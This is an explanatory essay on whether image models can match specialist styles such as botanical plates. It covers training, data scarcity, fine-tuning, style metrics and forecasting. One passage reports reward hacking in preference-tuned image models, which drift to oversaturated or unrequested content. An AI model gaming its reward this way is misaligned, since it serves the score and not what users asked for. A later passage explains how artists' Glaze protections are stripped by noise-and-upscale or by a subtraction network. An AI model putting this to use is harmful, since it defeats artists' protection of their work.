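# Will image models match specialist illustration styles? What forecasts about creative tools have got right and wrong

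## What does it mean for an image model to match a specialist style?

An image model is a computer system that produces pictures from a written description (the prompt), example pictures, or both. OpenAI's ChatGPT Images, Google's Nano Banana and Midjourney are among the best known, and all of them produce polished work in familiar styles, such as the holiday photograph or the film poster.

A specialist style is a way of illustrating whose conventions only a trained minority knows and can check. Examples include anatomical plates, architectural drawings and the plates that botanists publish with a new species. Pixel art, the blocky style of early video games, is another, though its specialists are mostly hobbyists and game artists. People disagree about how soon image models will match such styles, partly because they mean different things by "match".

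### How an image model makes a picture

Developers start with a huge collection of captioned pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists its sources only in broad categories: public internet data, data from partner companies, and material from users and human trainers. Most image models use one of two designs, diffusion or token prediction, and *LACON* (2026), a paper on training from unfiltered data, notes that both depend heavily on such collections.

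Diffusion training begins by ruining pictures. As Shirvani explains in *Image Generation Models* (2026), the training program takes a picture $x_0$, picks a step $t$ at random, and mixes in random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so at late steps almost nothing of the picture remains. A neural network receives the noisy version and predicts the noise in it, and training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts.

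The prompt steers this clean-up. In a common method, the network predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the caption $c$ and once without it, and the system exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t,c)-w\,\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)$$

At $w=0$ the caption has its ordinary influence. A larger $w$ gives sharper pictures, but Shirvani notes that very large values worsen the score on a standard measure of realism.

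Token prediction is more like the way a chatbot writes text. OpenAI's first DALL-E turned each 256-by-256-pixel picture into a 32-by-32 grid of tokens, each one an entry in a learned codebook of picture fragments. A network then learned to predict those 1,024 tokens one after another, starting from the caption. *Know, then Draw* (2026) describes a model that combines the two designs by first predicting tokens from the prompt and then rendering them by diffusion. Some products add a planning stage. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the product's "thinking mode" can reason about a request and search the web while producing the final picture. Users can also push a model towards a style by fine-tuning it (training the finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples) or by giving it a reference image to imitate.

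Neither basic training objective has a separate term for whether the picture is factually accurate. If the strokes look right, a flower with the wrong number of seeds adds very little to the training error, because the seeds take up few pixels. Web search or a good reference image may supply the missing fact, but the model still has to draw it correctly.

### Three layers of a specialist style

The surface look is the line, colour and texture that anyone can see. Conventions are the rules of the genre. In pixel art, every visible dot sits on one regular grid and takes its colour from a small palette. A picture can look like pixel art from a distance even if its "pixels" vary in size and it uses hundreds of colours. Ball (2026), in *AI Image Generation*, a guide based partly on experiments with game sprites, recommends using ordinary code for exact matters such as sizing and palettes.

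Correctness means that the picture shows its subject accurately. In *Beyond Pattern Recognition*, Kawalec-Rutkowska and Simka (2026) reject artistic licence as an excuse for errors in anatomy. They consider an invented blood vessel or a misplaced nerve a critical failure that can mislead a student or misinform a surgeon.

A real botanical plate has all three layers. In 2018 the botanical illustrator Lucy Smith spent a night in a greenhouse at Kew Gardens in London, waiting for a giant water lily to open. Kew horticulturist Carlos Magdalena suspected it was an unknown species. Smith measured, dissected and drew the flower before the gardens opened, as National Geographic recounts in *The Artists Who Capture Plants in Stunning Detail* (2026). The species was named *Victoria boliviana* four years later.

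The surface look of such work is fairly easy to describe. Journals mostly print black-and-white pen-and-ink drawings, with crisp outlines and fine dots for shading.

The conventions take longer. *Revised Species Delimitation in the Giant Water Lily Genus Victoria* (Smith, Magdalena and colleagues, 2022) has a plate with eleven lettered views. In order, they include the habit (the whole plant as it grows), the underside of the leaf, the profile of its rim, the bud both whole and cut lengthwise, the flower on its first and second nights, the ovule, the stamens and the seed. The plates for the two older species follow the same order, with an extra view of the fruit for one of them, so a botanist can compare the three plates letter by letter. Scale matters too. A sample pitcher-plant label in Royal Botanic Garden Sydney's *Margaret Flockton Award Label Template* (2025) covers ten lettered parts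 at five different scales, from 5 centimetres down to 1.6 millimetres. The garden's rules for the award, an annual prize for scientific plant drawing, advise against notes such as "×3" because they become meaningless once a printer shrinks the page, while a drawn scale bar shrinks with the drawing.

Then there is the plant itself. Smith and colleagues separate the three species by traits such as these:

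| Trait | *V. amazonica* | *V. boliviana* | *V. cruziana* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovules in each chamber of the ovary | 20–28 | 8–14 | 20–25 |
| Seed size (mm) | 7–8 × 9–10 | 12–13 × 16–17 | 8–9 × 9–10 |
| Prickles on the back of the outer petals | 55–330 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
| Innermost petals on the first night | dark red or maroon | white | white |

A plate of *V. boliviana* with 24 ovules in a chamber is therefore wrong, however good the drawing is. But a checker also has to know which numbers can vary. The ovary may have 25 to 40 chambers, and the number differs between flowers on the same plant. The flower always has four large outer petals, which botanists call tepals. A layperson can't tell from the drawing that 31 chambers is acceptable but five outer tepals is a mistake.

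An illustrator gets these facts from the specimen, which sometimes turns out to be a different species from the one requested. Deborah Lambkin, another illustrator in National Geographic's account, was drawing a coneflower identified as *Echinacea pallida*. The botanist had said its pollen would be white, but it looked yellow. The plant turned out to be *Echinacea simulata*, and the botanist changed the subject of the paper. An image model given only the name "*Echinacea pallida*" could have drawn that species accurately without revealing that the specimen was a different one.

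### Four standards of matching

The lowest standard is that the picture passes with lay viewers. Plants that cannot exist have already met it. Aloi (2025), in *Fighting a new invasive species*, describes ten-foot hostas and bright teal geraniums circulating on social media, where commenters ask where to buy them. (Some of the commenters may be bots, as Aloi concedes, but others are clearly people.)

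The next standard is winning blind votes, in which people choose between two pictures without knowing which model or person made them. This is harder because the picture has to beat a rival, not just avoid suspicion. The vote still mostly tests surface appearance, unless the voters know the field and have time to check.

The third standard is a specialist's checklist. Royal Botanic Garden Sydney's *Margaret Flockton Award 2025* (2025), for example, requires artists to submit a full plate showing the plant's habit and diagnostic features, with a written description of the species for the judges to compare it with. It lists accuracy first among the judging criteria, followed by technical merit, reproducibility, composition and artistic merit. The drawing must also keep its detail when reduced to 67% of its size. Scale bars are only strongly recommended, so a forecaster using this checklist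 would still have to decide which rules count. Bord Bia's *Bloom 26 Botanical Floral Judging Guidelines* (2026), for a show run by the Irish food board, has judges consider beauty and atmosphere in some of the artwork, but for botanical art the first question is whether the plant is identifiable.

Checklists are strict partly because every item has to be right. If each of eleven views is right nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, the whole plate is right only 31% of the time ($0.9^{11}$). *IGenBench* (2026), a test of infographics, found a similar gap between passing individual checks and getting a whole picture right. ByteDance's image model Seedream 4.5 passed 61% of the individual checks but got everything right in just 6% of its pictures. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 55% and 12%. OpenAI has since released two newer generations, so these figures are better evidence about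 checklists than about today's models.

One picture can easily meet the first two standards and fail the third. A handsome generated plate of *V. boliviana* might have confident ink lines and eleven neat letters, but wrongly show 24 ovules in a chamber and seeds the size of those in related species. Lay viewers would accept it, and it could well win a blind vote against Smith's plate, since few voters would count ovules. A botanist with the description at hand would reject it in about a minute.

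Measurements show a similar pattern. *AIBench* (2026) used AI models to grade generated figures for academic papers against the originals. GPT-Image-1.5 beat the originals on looks, 57.5 to 51.1, but trailed them on all four measures of content. On whether the right components were present, it scored 66.2 against 82.7. These are averages from AI graders, which are quite different from the judgments of a panel of people looking at one picture. The originals also fell well short of 100, so a fair test should hold human work to the same checklist. A more direct example is a plant picture discussed on the forum of iNaturalist, a site for recording wildlife. In the thread *AI generated image passed the Computer Vision test*, a botanist calls the picture deceiving but can tell that the plant does not exist because it mixes two incompatible leaf arrangements.

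The highest standard is for a client to accept a whole commission. Smith, in *Working as a Scientific Botanical Illustrator Part 1*, shows a page of instructions from a botanist who needed three new genera and one new species of palm drawn for a single book, with notes on what each plate should include. Smith adds that particular plant families often have their own conventions, which the illustrator has to learn from earlier plates. Getting one palm right on the fifth attempt would not satisfy that client, because the plates have to be consistent with one another and correcting one detail must not change the rest of the drawing.

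### What makes a forecast checkable

The prediction "AI will soon draw as well as botanical illustrators" can't be proved wrong, because it sets no deadline and no test. A checkable forecast has a date, a probability and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 35% probability that, by 31 December 2028, an image model on public sale, given a species description and ten photographs, will produce a plate in which two of three named botanical illustrators find no error.

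A model with a 10% chance of success on each try has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, so the answer may depend on how many attempts the rule allows and who picks the best one. The rule should also specify whether a person may retouch the result.

Two more terms help in judging a record of forecasts. The base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which the predicted thing happened. Suppose someone collects ten old forecasts that a machine would master some creative task by a given year, and four came true. The base rate is 40%, a sensible starting point for an eleventh forecast of the same kind, before looking at its particulars. (Deciding which old forecasts count as comparable is usually where the argument starts.)

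The Brier score measures how good the stated probabilities were. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For someone who said 90% each time, the four hits score 0.01 each and the six misses 0.81, for an average of 0.49. Someone who said 40% every time would average 0.24, slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. To do much better, a forecaster has to separate the likely cases from the unlikely ones. A forecaster who said 80% for five cases, four of which came true, and 10% for the other five, none of which did, would average 0.085.

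Forecasts also differ in whether they predict capability or adoption. A capability forecast predicts that a tool will be able to do a task. An adoption forecast predicts that people will use the tool for the task, or lose work to it. Either can come true without the other. Kawalec-Rutkowska and Simka think an accurate AI for anatomical drawing is feasible, but that the profession is too small to pay for building one, so they expect the ability to arrive as a by-product of medical AI. They also observe that marketers and concept artists adopted image models quickly because their clients mostly want a mood or a quick idea and accept loose details. Their own prediction, that AI is unlikely to replace medical illustrators and will assist them instead, is an adoption forecast with no date or number.

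The fourth standard of matching belongs partly to each kind. A client may reject flawless plates over copyright concerns, or accept flawed ones because they cost almost nothing.

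## Why are rare styles harder to learn, and can a few examples make up for it?

The main argument for expecting slow progress in specialist styles is that image models have few examples to learn from. The web has a huge number of captioned photographs of dogs but very few plates of *Victoria boliviana*. The usual reply is that a user with ten good plates can give them to the model directly, either by fine-tuning it or by attaching them to the prompt. This works fairly well for the surface look of a style and less reliably for its conventions, and it can't supply facts about a plant that the plates don't show.

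### What a tenfold rise in examples buys

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, tested how much a model's performance on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in training. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects and scenes, from 27 test sets and counted them in five public collections of captioned pictures. A picture counted only if its caption named the concept and a tagging program found it in the image. They then looked at the performance of 24 image models and 10 versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with captions but cannot generate them.

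Performance rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the count:

$$s(n)\approx a+b\log_{10}n$$

Here $n$ is the number of matching training pictures, $s$ is the score, and $b$ is the number of points the score gains each time $n$ rises tenfold. In an invented example, a model scores 30% on a concept with 100 pictures and gains 10 points per tenfold rise. It scores 40% at 1,000 pictures, 50% at 10,000 and 60% at 100,000. The first 10-point gain takes 900 extra pictures and the last takes 90,000, which is more plates than anyone will draw of one water lily.

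The training data is also more likely to contain near-copies of the test pictures for common concepts, which could explain the pattern by itself. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues repeated the analysis on a CLIP model trained on a collection of 200 million pictures after the 50 million most similar to the test pictures had been removed. Performance fell, but the straight-line relationship remained. It also held for a model trained only on synthetic pictures and captions.

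Collecting more web pages may not fix the shortage. Over two-thirds of the concepts were nearly absent from the collections, relative to their size, and concepts that were rare in one collection tended to be rare in the others. In 5% to 36% of the picture-caption pairs, depending on the collection, the two also had no concept in common. A scanned plate captioned "Plate 12", for example, gives the model another picture but little information about which words go with it.

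The same paper also contains some evidence against a gloomy forecast. Its authors built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, half of which had fewer than about 100 matching pictures in a collection of 400 million. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of 1,000 object classes. But the larger models were closing the gap. These four all learned from the same collection of about two billion pictures:

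| CLIP model | Size (millions of weights) | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on rare concepts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 151 | 66.6% | 41.8% | 24.8 |
| ViT-L-14 | 428 | 75.3% | 51.0% | 24.2 |
| ViT-H-14 | 986 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 18.9 |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 2,540 | 80.1% | 63.5% | 16.6 |

Accuracy on rare concepts rose by 22 points from the smallest model to the largest, without any new data. The log-linear formula compares common and rare concepts within one model. It doesn't predict how accurate a larger model will be on a concept with the same number of pictures. Anyone who uses the formula to argue that progress must be slow is assuming that the line stays the same for larger models. Udandarao and colleagues list the effect of model size on the slope as an open question.

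The evidence is also thinner for drawing than for recognition. The main results for image models rest on automatic scores of how attractive the images are and how well they match the prompt. Existing human ratings showed an inconsistent trend, so the researchers had six people judge whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 had drawn 360 public figures correctly. The log-linear pattern appeared in this small study too.

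Later tests mostly agree with this finding. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) asked image models to put two things in one picture and found that they succeeded more often when the nouns were common. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared natural pictures with the output of four image models and found that the mismatch tended to be larger for rare concepts. Image models are also less accurate on rare architectural styles. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) extended the result for CLIP to pairs of objects that the model had seen only separately.

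*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) found the same straight-line relationship, and a way to weaken it by showing a CLIP-type model rare concepts more often during training. The model did better on those concepts than a standard one that had seen twice as many samples, and lost almost no performance on common ones. Developers can therefore get more out of the pictures they already have of a rare subject. Neither OpenAI nor Google publishes its training data, so outsiders can't count the botanical plates in it or tell whether either company uses this method for them.

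### How many pictures does a style need?

All of this concerns objects more than styles. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024) tries to find the number of training pictures at which a model starts to imitate a style recognisably. Verma, Rassin and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures in each of 800 art styles with early versions of Stable Diffusion and scored how closely they resembled real works in those styles. Then they sorted the styles by how many training pictures each had and used a statistical program to find where the scores jump.

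In Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, the jump came at 112 pictures for classical styles and 198 for modern ones. In version 2.1, which had a larger training collection, it came at 185 and 241. An art expert's ratings of five pictures in each of 20 styles matched the threshold 95% of the time.

The thresholds depend on counting pictures correctly, which is hard. The model seemed able to imitate Gustav Adolf Mossa, a French Symbolist painter, from only 19 pictures, until the researchers found another 15,850 under "Mossa" alone. They also assumed that every picture of a style teaches the model equally well, which they admit is not generally true.

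Still, a couple of hundred pictures is not many. There are presumably far more botanical plates than that overall, but there may be fewer for a small plant family with its own conventions. Reaching the threshold also means only that the style becomes recognisable, not that a botanist would accept the plate.

Having plenty of training pictures doesn't guarantee having the right ones either. Verma and colleagues counted about 213,000 for Van Gogh, but a model that has seen all of them can still reduce his style to a few famous paintings. In *Beyond Starry Night*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four image models 1,000 neutral scene descriptions with Van Gogh's name attached. About 55% of the resulting pictures had an unrequested swirling *Starry Night* sky, and about 17% had unrequested cypresses. With the Chinese painter Qi Baishi's name, about 45% had unrequested mountains, pines or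 mist. A request for a botanical plate could plausibly bring in yellowed paper and ornate lettering in the same way, because most of the botanical plates people post are decorative antique prints.

Subjects can drift towards the familiar too. *RADIANCE* (2026) describes how a model asked for a dolphin with thorns tends to draw an ordinary dolphin and leave out the thorns, even if it can draw both separately. Similarly, a botanical plate of *V. boliviana* might come out looking more like its better-known relative *V. amazonica*, and most people would not notice the error because it would still look like a good giant water lily.

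### Why popular taste flattens styles

Rare styles face another problem after the main training, when developers tune the model on human preferences. They collect votes between pairs of pictures, train a second network (the reward model) to predict the votes, and adjust the image model so that its pictures score higher. A penalty usually keeps it from straying too far from where it started. In the standard form of this tuning, the developer looks for the distribution of pictures $p$ that maximises

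$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[r(x,c)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

where $r$ is the predicted score of picture $x$ for prompt $c$, $p_0$ is the original model, KL measures how far the new model has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each picture's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that for some prompt the original model makes half its pictures glossy and half in pen and ink, and that the glossy ones score one point higher. At $\beta=1$, the tuned model makes 73% of its pictures glossy. At $\beta=0.25$, where the tuning is stronger, it makes 98% glossy. Strong tuning can therefore almost eliminate pen and ink even when voters only mildly prefer glossy pictures on average.

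Researchers see this in practice. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows tuned models producing similar faces, styles, layouts and tones for varied prompts. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists oversaturated colours and artificial textures among the symptoms of reward hacking. In one training run in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the images drifted towards an animation style late in the tuning and began to include people nobody had requested.

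A style that most voters find plain is at a disadvantage here. *Position* (2025), a paper against tuning every model to one standard of beauty, found that reward models gave lower scores to pictures that faithfully followed unconventional requests, and scored historically important artworks far below AI-generated pictures. It also found that image models produced conventionally pretty pictures even when the instructions explicitly asked for something else. Black-and-white stippling on an empty background might suffer in the same way, though the paper's examples come from art, not science.

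But developers cause this problem, and they can undo it. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) reports that the image company Krea blamed a loss of stylistic variety on the field's focus on measurable correctness, such as the right number of fingers or a wine glass filled to the brim. According to a summary of Krea's findings in *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), mixing people with different tastes gave bland compromises, while fewer than a million excellent pictures were enough for strong gains. Krea therefore tuned towards one taste. The resulting model, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, matched some closed models in preference tests, according to its developer. Chen and colleagues also report a tuning method that improves results on both preference and variety. A developer could tune a model to the taste of botanical illustrators if it considered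 that worth the money.

### Teaching a finished model from a few pictures

Verma and colleagues' threshold of a few hundred pictures applies to the main training, where the examples are scattered among billions of others. Fine-tuning concentrates on the chosen examples, so it can work with far fewer. People have mostly used three methods, which differ in how much of the model they change.

Textual inversion changes none of it. Gal and colleagues, who introduced the method in *An Image Is Worth One Word* (2022), add a made-up word to the model's vocabulary and use three to five pictures to find out what it should mean. Inside the model, every word is a list of numbers. Training works by noise prediction as before, with the new word in the caption, but the model stays frozen and only the word's numbers $v$ change to reduce the error:

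$$v^*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c(v))\big\|^2$$

In the first version of Stable Diffusion, $v$ has 768 numbers. The file is tiny and can't damage the model, but it can only point to something the model can already draw, so it is of little use if the model has never learned to stipple properly.

DreamBooth (Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) goes to the other extreme and trains the entire network, which has about 860 million weights in the first version of Stable Diffusion. It also starts with three to five pictures, of a particular dog, for example, and captions each one with a rare identifier plus an ordinary noun, such as "a [V] dog". This training could make the model forget what other dogs look like. To prevent that, the original model first generates a set of ordinary dog pictures, and the training program mixes them in with the caption "a dog".

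LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap compromise that Hu and colleagues (2021) invented for language models. Most of a network's weights sit in large tables of numbers. If $W$ is one such table, LoRA leaves it frozen and trains a correction, the product of two thin tables:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-16 LoRA uses a $B$ of 4,096 by 16 and an $A$ of 16 by 4,096. $A$ reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and $B$ expands those back to 4,096. $W$ has 16,777,216 weights, while $A$ and $B$ together have $2\times4{,}096\times16=131{,}072$, or 0.8% as many. For 100 such tables at two bytes per weight, the add-on takes up about 26 megabytes, while the tables themselves take up 3.4 gigabytes.

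An illustrator who wanted a LoRA for botanical plates might collect 30 of them and caption each with a description of its contents and an invented word for the style. $B$ starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as it would without the LoRA. Training on the plates then changes only $A$ and $B$. Afterwards, a user can load the LoRA, include the invented word in a prompt, and scale $BA$ up or down to make the style stronger or weaker.

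The add-on learns whatever the 30 plates have in common, wanted or not. If they are all orchids, other plants may come out looking like orchids. If the lettered views always follow the same order, the model has some chance of learning that order. But the number of ovules has as little effect on the training error as it did in the original training, and 30 plates of other species contain no information about how many ovules *V. boliviana* has.

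Developers use LoRA to fill gaps in their own data. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes training LoRAs on small samples of distinctive styles, generating synthetic pictures with them, and mixing a small share of these pictures into the main model's later training. The added pictures could take a style past Verma and colleagues' threshold of a few hundred pictures, although any mistakes in the LoRA's drawings would also enter the training data. LoRA is still in use, and Krea (2026) released an open base model, Krea 2, partly so that people could train LoRAs on it.

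### Reference images and planning

Many users no longer need to train a model. They attach a reference image, and the model generates a new picture from the reference and the prompt without changing its weights. Artlist (2026), which sells access to many image models, lists up to 16 reference images per edit for OpenAI's GPT Image models, including versions 2.5 and 2.6.

Reference images work best when each has a specific purpose. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* tells users to number them and state what each one is for, such as subject, style or background. One of its examples supplies a piece of pixel art and asks for a man on a motorcycle in the same style. For a botanical plate, a user could attach three published plates for the style and a dozen photographs to show what the specimen looks like. This is much closer to how Lucy Smith worked at Kew than prompting with only the species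 name, although Smith could also cut the flower open when something was unclear.

*Adventures in pixel space* (2025), a blog post, compares five ways of putting a picture into a given style, including LoRAs. Attaching the original picture to a prompt in GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, gave better results than anything the blogger had seen from other models. This is one person's experience with popular styles such as Studio Ghibli's. OpenAI has since released several generations of image models. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), it promises closer adherence to both reference photographs and visual styles but gives no figures.

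Handling many references at once is still hard. *LongBanana* (2026) tests this with expert-verified checklists. Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 78.4 out of 100, ahead of Seedream 4 at 63.6 and the much older GPT Image 1 at 61.8. As with the infographics in *IGenBench*, the share of pictures with no errors may be much lower than these averages. OpenAI warns in its prompting guide that repeated edits can alter details the user wanted to keep. A botanist who asks for one more stamen would therefore have to check the whole plate again. If a region has to stay identical, OpenAI recommends pasting the approved change into the original.

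Missing information and poor drawing are separate problems. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) trains an agent to search the web for reference images before an image model draws. The references improved Nano Banana Pro's results on subjects that require specific knowledge. With the open model Qwen-Image, the picture sometimes came out wrong even when the agent had found the right information.

Planning helps with the first problem. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a test of difficult prompts, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 drew it, which raised the image model's strict score from 14.9 to 33.0. A smaller program made for rewriting prompts barely improved the score, so the gain apparently came from GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and not just from longer prompts. According to Artlist, GPT Image 2.6 lets users set how much the model plans before it draws.

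Xing and colleagues built Atelier, a planner specifically for artists' styles. A language model first lists which parts of the scene must stay, which may change, which period of the artist's work applies, and which clichés to avoid. The system then looks up real paintings and small patches of brushwork, generates candidates, uses two other models to criticise them, and tries again. A version for botanical illustration might store a journal's house rules in the same way.

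A plan can be wrong. When Atelier's planner inferred the period of a Van Gogh painting from a written caption, its first answer was right only 38% to 40% of the time.

### Drawing with code

Some conventions are simple enough to enforce with an ordinary program, as Ball recommends for sizing and palettes. If the program can only fill squares on a 64-by-64 grid from a palette of 16 colours, every picture it makes obeys those two rules of pixel art. A program can also draw a scale bar at exactly the right length, and give a wall in an architectural drawing exact coordinates instead of drawing it as a slightly wobbly row of dark pixels.

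Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Code Carry Artistic Style?*, tried to store painting styles this way. Their program, CodeArtist, has separate parts for palette, brushwork and texture. A coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) describes the scene as shapes and strokes, and CodeArtist paints them in the chosen style. Over 30 tasks and six language models, agents using CodeArtist scored an average of 38.42 out of 100, compared with 34.93 for agents that looked at the original artwork and wrote all the drawing code themselves. Using CodeArtist also halved the time and cost.

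So the style carries over, and a flaw in the brush code needs fixing only once. But 38 is a low score, and it came from an AI judge that agreed with people's preferences about 75% of the time when neither side called a tie. These programs also imitate painterly styles, where exactness is not the main appeal. Pixel art or floor plans would be a fairer test for specialist work.

A version of GPT Image 2.6 produces vector files from a prompt. These files store a picture as lines and shapes, which stay sharp at any size and which an illustrator can edit one by one. According to Artlist, this version suits logos and icons, but it simplifies detailed scenes and takes no reference images. These limits rule out using it for most specialist plates for now, though perhaps not for a simple diagram.

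### Measuring whether a style matches

Claims that one method captures a style better than another need a measure. Somepalli and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, trained a network on pictures with style labels so that it gives pictures in the same style similar lists of numbers, whatever they depict. The style similarity of two pictures is then the cosine of the angle between their lists $u$ and $v$:

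$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. Verma and colleagues used this measure to find their thresholds. Styles with few training pictures scored around 0.2, and the best reached 0.76. They note that the measure separates styles less cleanly than a comparable network separates faces. They used it both to decide which training pictures really showed a style and to score the imitations, so anything it misses affects both steps. The art expert's ratings followed the scores closely (a correlation of 0.91), which is reassuring, although there was only one expert.

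Xing and colleagues compared whole sets of pictures instead. Their measure is roughly how far the points representing the generated pictures would have to move to match those for an artist's real works, so lower is better. On recreating Van Gogh paintings, GPT-Image-2 scored 66.55 with a careful prompt, and Atelier lowered this to 64.22. These scores have no natural unit, and it is hard to tell whether a trained viewer would notice a difference of 2.33.

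A machine, at least, can apparently still distinguish real paint from generated paint close up. Xing and colleagues trained a network to tell small patches of genuine Qi Baishi paintings from patches by other painters and from AI imitations. It sorted 89% of unseen patches into the right group.

A more basic limitation for specialist styles is that these measures reward general likeness, so a plate with the wrong number of ovules or no scale bar would score almost the same as a correct one. The measures may also work less well for scientific illustrators, who often try to keep their style restrained. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025), a test with 1.95 million pictures and 110 artists, found that style measures carried over to new settings better when the artist's style was pronounced.

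### What happened when models trained on an author's books

The best evidence that fine-tuning can satisfy experts comes from prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with graduate training in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same. Expert and lay readers then chose between the human and AI passages in blind votes.

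When the AI was only prompted, the experts strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratio in favour of AI was 0.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 0.13 for quality of writing, where 1 would mean no preference. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the ratios rose to 8.16 and 1.87. An AI detector that had flagged 97% of the prompted passages flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned model's passages. Much of the reversal happened because fine-tuning removed typical AI habits, such as clichés. The median cost was $81 per author.

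For pictures, this suggests that fine-tuning can remove the common look, and that experts can change their minds quickly once it has gone. But the result may not carry over directly. A novel contains thousands of sentences in its author's style, while a portfolio of 200 plates provides only 200 examples. The readers also judged the style and quality of invented passages, with no specimen to check them against.

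A proper visual equivalent would commission trained illustrators to imitate a named colleague, fine-tune an image model on that colleague's portfolio, and have other illustrators vote blind on the results. Xing and colleagues come closest, with blind votes from 15 art-trained raters, five of whom had formal training in art history, studio practice or art education. But they compared only AI systems, so the votes can't show whether any system matched a human imitator.

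### Refusals and protective tools

A model that can imitate a style may still be prevented from doing so. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it set the model to refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist. It continued to allow the broader styles of studios, which is why so many people made Studio Ghibli pictures that month. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes checks on the prompt, any attached pictures and the finished image. It includes test results for categories such as violence and hate but not for artists' styles, so it is unclear how strictly the newer model refuses those requests. These checks don't apply to someone who runs an open model with a LoRA on their own computer.

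Some artists try to protect their work themselves. Glaze, a free program from Shan and colleagues (2023) at the University of Chicago, changes a picture very slightly before the artist puts it online. It first makes a copy of the picture in a quite different style, for example turning a charcoal drawing into an abstract painting. Then it looks for a faint change $\delta$ that makes the original resemble that copy to the part of an image model that extracts features, $\Phi$:

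$$\min_\delta\;\big\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x_{\text{other style}})\big\|\quad\text{with }\delta\text{ too small to bother a viewer}$$

A model fine-tuned on protected pictures learns the wrong style. In the developers' surveys, artists judged the protection successful more than 92% of the time under normal conditions.

Attackers soon found ways round this protection. Hönig and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, showed that simple steps, such as adding a little noise and then enlarging the picture with an AI upscaler, were enough to make good imitations possible again. *LightShed* (2025) trained a network to recognise the protective pattern and subtract it. Artists also have to choose a protection before publishing, while anyone who saved the file can wait for a better attack.

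These barriers mostly protect individuals. A request for a plate in the style of a particular living illustrator might be refused, and that illustrator could put new work through Glaze. But a request for "a black-and-white botanical plate with eleven lettered views" doesn't name anyone, and the conventions for such a plate are in published rules and in old books that nobody can now protect.

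## How convincing do the pictures look, and how fast has that improved?

Image models have improved quickly despite the shortage of rare examples, and many people expect specialist work to follow. Their main evidence is a set of ratings computed from blind votes, which suggest that voters would prefer pictures from OpenAI's best image model of September 2026 to those from its 2022 model, DALL-E 2, about 98 times in 100. But the votes measure what ordinary viewers prefer, mostly on ordinary prompts, so they are much weaker evidence about specialist work such as botanical plates.

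### How votes become a rating

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, collects blind votes between pictures that different models made from the same prompt. A statistical program then fits all the votes at once and gives each model a single number, its Elo rating. If one model's rating is $D$ points above another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

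A gap of zero means 50%, a gap of 100 means 64%, and a gap of 400 means 91%. These are the ratings of OpenAI's main models in late September 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, with the gains worked out from them:

| Model | Release | Rating | Gain over the model above | Expected wins against it | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Sep 2022 | 542 | – | – | – |
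| DALL-E 3 | Sep 2023 | 776 | 234 | 79% | 20 |
| GPT Image 1 | Apr 2025 | 1010 | 234 | 79% | 12 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | Dec 2025 | 1105 | 95 | 63% | 12 |
| GPT Image 2 | Apr 2026 | 1171 | 66 | 59% | 17 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | Sep 2026 | 1195 | 24 | 53% | 5 |

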